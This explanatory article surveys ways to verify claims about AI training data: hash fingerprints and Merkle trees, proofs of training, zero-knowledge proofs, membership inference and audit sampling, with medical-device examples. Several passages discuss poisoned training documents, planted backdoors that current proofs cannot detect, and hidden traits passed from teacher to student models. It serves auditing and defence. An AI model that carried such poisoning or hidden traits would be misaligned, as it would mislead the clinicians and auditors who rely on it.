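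Hardware could explain much of the raw difference in recall rates. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that are software alone. If devices with hardware made up 5% of those with a reported study, 57% of those without a study and 51% of those that do not mention one, these two recall rates would reproduce every percentage in the table, even if clinical studies made no difference. Ren and colleagues' model accounts for hardware, but the analysis by Lee and colleagues does not.

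Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and the odds of a recall were 5.9 times higher for their devices. This is probably because these companies sell more units, so more users can find faults, although Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch early may contribute.

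The makers of the 180 devices in the last row may have run studies that never appeared in the public summaries. The recall rate for these devices is close to the rate for devices without a study. That could be because most of the 180 had no study, or because both groups contained a lot of hardware. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. They note, however, that a lack of published evidence need not mean weak oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see.

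The two recall studies start from largely the same list of devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also concern clinical studies, and neither tests whether missing details about training data predict a recall. The pattern gives a hospital good reason to ask the maker for the missing information, but it is too weak to show that a product with sparse documentation is a bad one.

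### Fingerprints of a data set

The easiest claim to check without relying on the developer's word is that nobody has altered the record. A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, call such a fingerprint a commitment, because a developer who has published it can no longer change the data unnoticed.

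A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, combines the fingerprints of many files in pairs until only one, the root, remains. In this example, the X-ray collection consists of four files: the training images (A), the training answers (B), the test images (C) and the test answers (D). Real fingerprints can have 78 digits, so the example uses whole numbers from 0 to 96 instead. The combination of a left fingerprint *x* and a right fingerprint *y* is the remainder when 3*x* + 7*y* + 5 is divided by 97.

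| Fingerprint | Calculation for the original files | Original | After a change to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From the file | 12 | 12 |
| B | From the file | 57 | 57 |
| C | From the file | 33 | 33 |
| D | From the file | 80 | 19 |
| AB | 3 × 12 + 7 × 57 + 5 = 440 | 52 | 52 |
| CD | 3 × 33 + 7 × 80 + 5 = 664 | 82 | 43 |
| Root | 3 × 52 + 7 × 82 + 5 = 735 | 56 | 74 |

The developer publishes the root, 56, before testing the model. If the developer later edits the test answers to improve the score, the root becomes 74 and no longer matches the published one. An auditor can check the test answers without seeing any X-rays. The developer hands over the test answers (file D) and two fingerprints, 33 for C and 52 for AB. The auditor computes the fingerprint of file D, 80, combines it with 33 to get 82, and combines 52 with 82 to get the published root, 56.

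Doubling the number of files adds only one fingerprint to this check. If each of the collection's 52,000 images had its own fingerprint, an auditor could verify any one of them using 16 other fingerprints. With the short fingerprints in the toy version, a forger who tried a few hundred altered files would probably find a match, but 78-digit fingerprints make that search infeasible.

A matching root establishes only that the files have not changed since the developer published the root. It does not show that the records in the files are true or that anyone trained a model on them. Fingerprints also cannot identify near-copies, because a reworded test question has a completely different fingerprint from the original. Comparing two lists of fingerprints can therefore reveal exact duplicates but cannot rule out leakage.

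### Proving which data trained a model

To show that a model was trained on a particular data set, a developer has to link the data to the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this problem *proof of training data*. In their method, the developer gives an auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor repeats the training between two saved copies of the auditor's choice and checks that the result is close to the second copy. It will not match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences.

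A dishonest developer might try to work backwards from the finished model to an innocent-looking data set. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the model's random starting parameters and the order of the examples from fingerprints of the data, so changing one example changes both. They also use checks that take less computation, adding about 1.3% to that of the original training. For a while after training on an example, a model predicts it unusually well, so each saved copy of the model should do best on the data that the developer says came just before it.

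The check that takes little compute can reveal that a developer skipped some of the declared data, but not that the developer added extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating the training reveals additions only in the stretches of training that the auditor repeats. Choi and colleagues' main experiment had 18 stretches, so if one had been doctored, an auditor who repeated two at random would have an 11% chance of finding it. Auditors can detect large additions, but not small ones, from unusually big changes in the model's parameters. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect planted backdoors.

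Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, spread the checking over the whole run. Their software records fingerprints of the data and the model at every update, and recomputes a random 1% of the updates. An auditor can then ask whether a particular example was or was not in the training data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower. If *k* updates used undeclared data, the chance of recomputing at least one of them is

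1 − 0.99^*k*.

This gives 92% for 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates, but only 5% for the same documents packed into five updates, although nobody has shown that poison concentrated in this way would work. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* need no such assumption. A developer can use them to prove to anyone that it ran a stated computation on fingerprinted data, without revealing the data. But according to Xia and colleagues, proving a single fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps that took half an hour would need about three weeks of proving. Special chips that certify which program they run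 are much faster, but then everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

All these methods aim to show that the developer used the declared data and ran the declared training program. They do not cover how people collected and labelled the data. If the declared data contain 250 poisoned documents, the proof will still be valid even though the model will be poisoned.

Some proofs establish a little more. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first proves that fingerprinted data produced a fingerprinted model, then answers auditors' questions about either. An auditor could learn how many images are labeled "collapsed lung" without seeing them, but not how many of those labels are correct. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof that a fingerprinted model reaches a claimed score on given passages of text. This prevents a company from publishing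 one model's score and selling another. The proof does not show which data trained the model, and the score is only as informative as the passages.

### What outsiders can prove without the developer's help

A newspaper that suspects a company of training a model on its articles has no logs or saved copies of the training data to examine. *Membership inference* is a way to test the suspicion from the model's behaviour, usually by checking whether the model predicts a text suspiciously well. Judging what is suspicious requires knowing how the model would behave if it had not been trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot find this out, because they would have to retrain the whole model without the text. The accuser therefore cannot put a limit on the rate of false accusations.

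A test for whether a model was trained on a particular text can raise a false alarm if the model has seen a near-copy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned language models on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set their test to raise a false alarm on 1% of unseen articles, but when a model had seen a different version of an unseen article, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time. A positive result therefore shows that the model saw the article or something very like it. This doesn't prove that a company used a particular newspaper's copy, but it may be enough for someone checking whether test questions leaked into the training data, since near-copies of those questions also inflate scores.

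*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on foundation models, tests of whether a single record was used in training do little better than guessing as the training data grow. The paper instead combines weak signals from many records to test whether a whole data set was used.

Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend marking data before publication so that its use in training can be detected later. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it, then later measure how well the model predicts that number compared with the other possible ones. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank highly, so the chance that it is among the best *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most *k*/*N*. For a place in the top 1,000 out of a billion, that is one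 in a million. A high rank is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the marked data, but a low rank does not rule this out, because the model may have trained on the number without retaining it.

### Auditors, fresh labels and fresh tests

Only people with access to the developer's files can check most of the stated process. An auditor could pick 50 X-rays at random and look for each one in the archive of the hospital named in its record. If all 50 are there, probably fewer than about 6% of the images have a false origin. The auditor could also ask each hospital how many images it supplied, and rerun the cleaning program on the raw files to see whether it removes 1,100 duplicates.

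Samples are a poor way to check one of the most important entries, the statement that no patient is in both the training and test sets. If 40 patients are in both, an auditor who receives a random tenth of the patients in each set has a 1% chance of seeing any given one of them in both samples, and only a 33% chance of finding at least one of the 40. With complete lists of patient numbers, a computer can find all 40 in seconds, so a developer who provides only samples, even large ones, is withholding what the auditor needs for this check.

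To check the reference answers, the auditor has experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original answers. If the record puts the error rate at 1% or less, a sample of 300 should contain about three errors at most. Finding 12 would refute the record, since that would happen less than once in 10,000 such audits if the record were correct. Finding three would be reassuring but would not confirm the record, because the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Even with access to the data, then, the auditor can refute the record more easily than confirm it, though a larger sample narrows the gap. The auditor, not the developer, has to choose the sample and should check its fingerprints against the published root, because otherwise the developer could hand over a cleaned-up copy.

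Relabelling establishes properties of the data, but finding out whether the model is accurate in use requires an independent test on new cases from the place where people will use it. No audit of Epic's files, for example, could have shown how badly its sepsis model would do at the University of Michigan. An independent test doesn't depend on the developer's record being true, but the record still saves work because the tester can see from it which hospitals supplied the training data and which groups of patients need extra cases.

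None of these methods can show that a model has no hidden unsafe behaviour. For example, a student model can pick up hidden traits from number sequences generated by its teacher. The only useful entry in the record is then the teacher's name, which gives an auditor a reason to test the student for the same traits.
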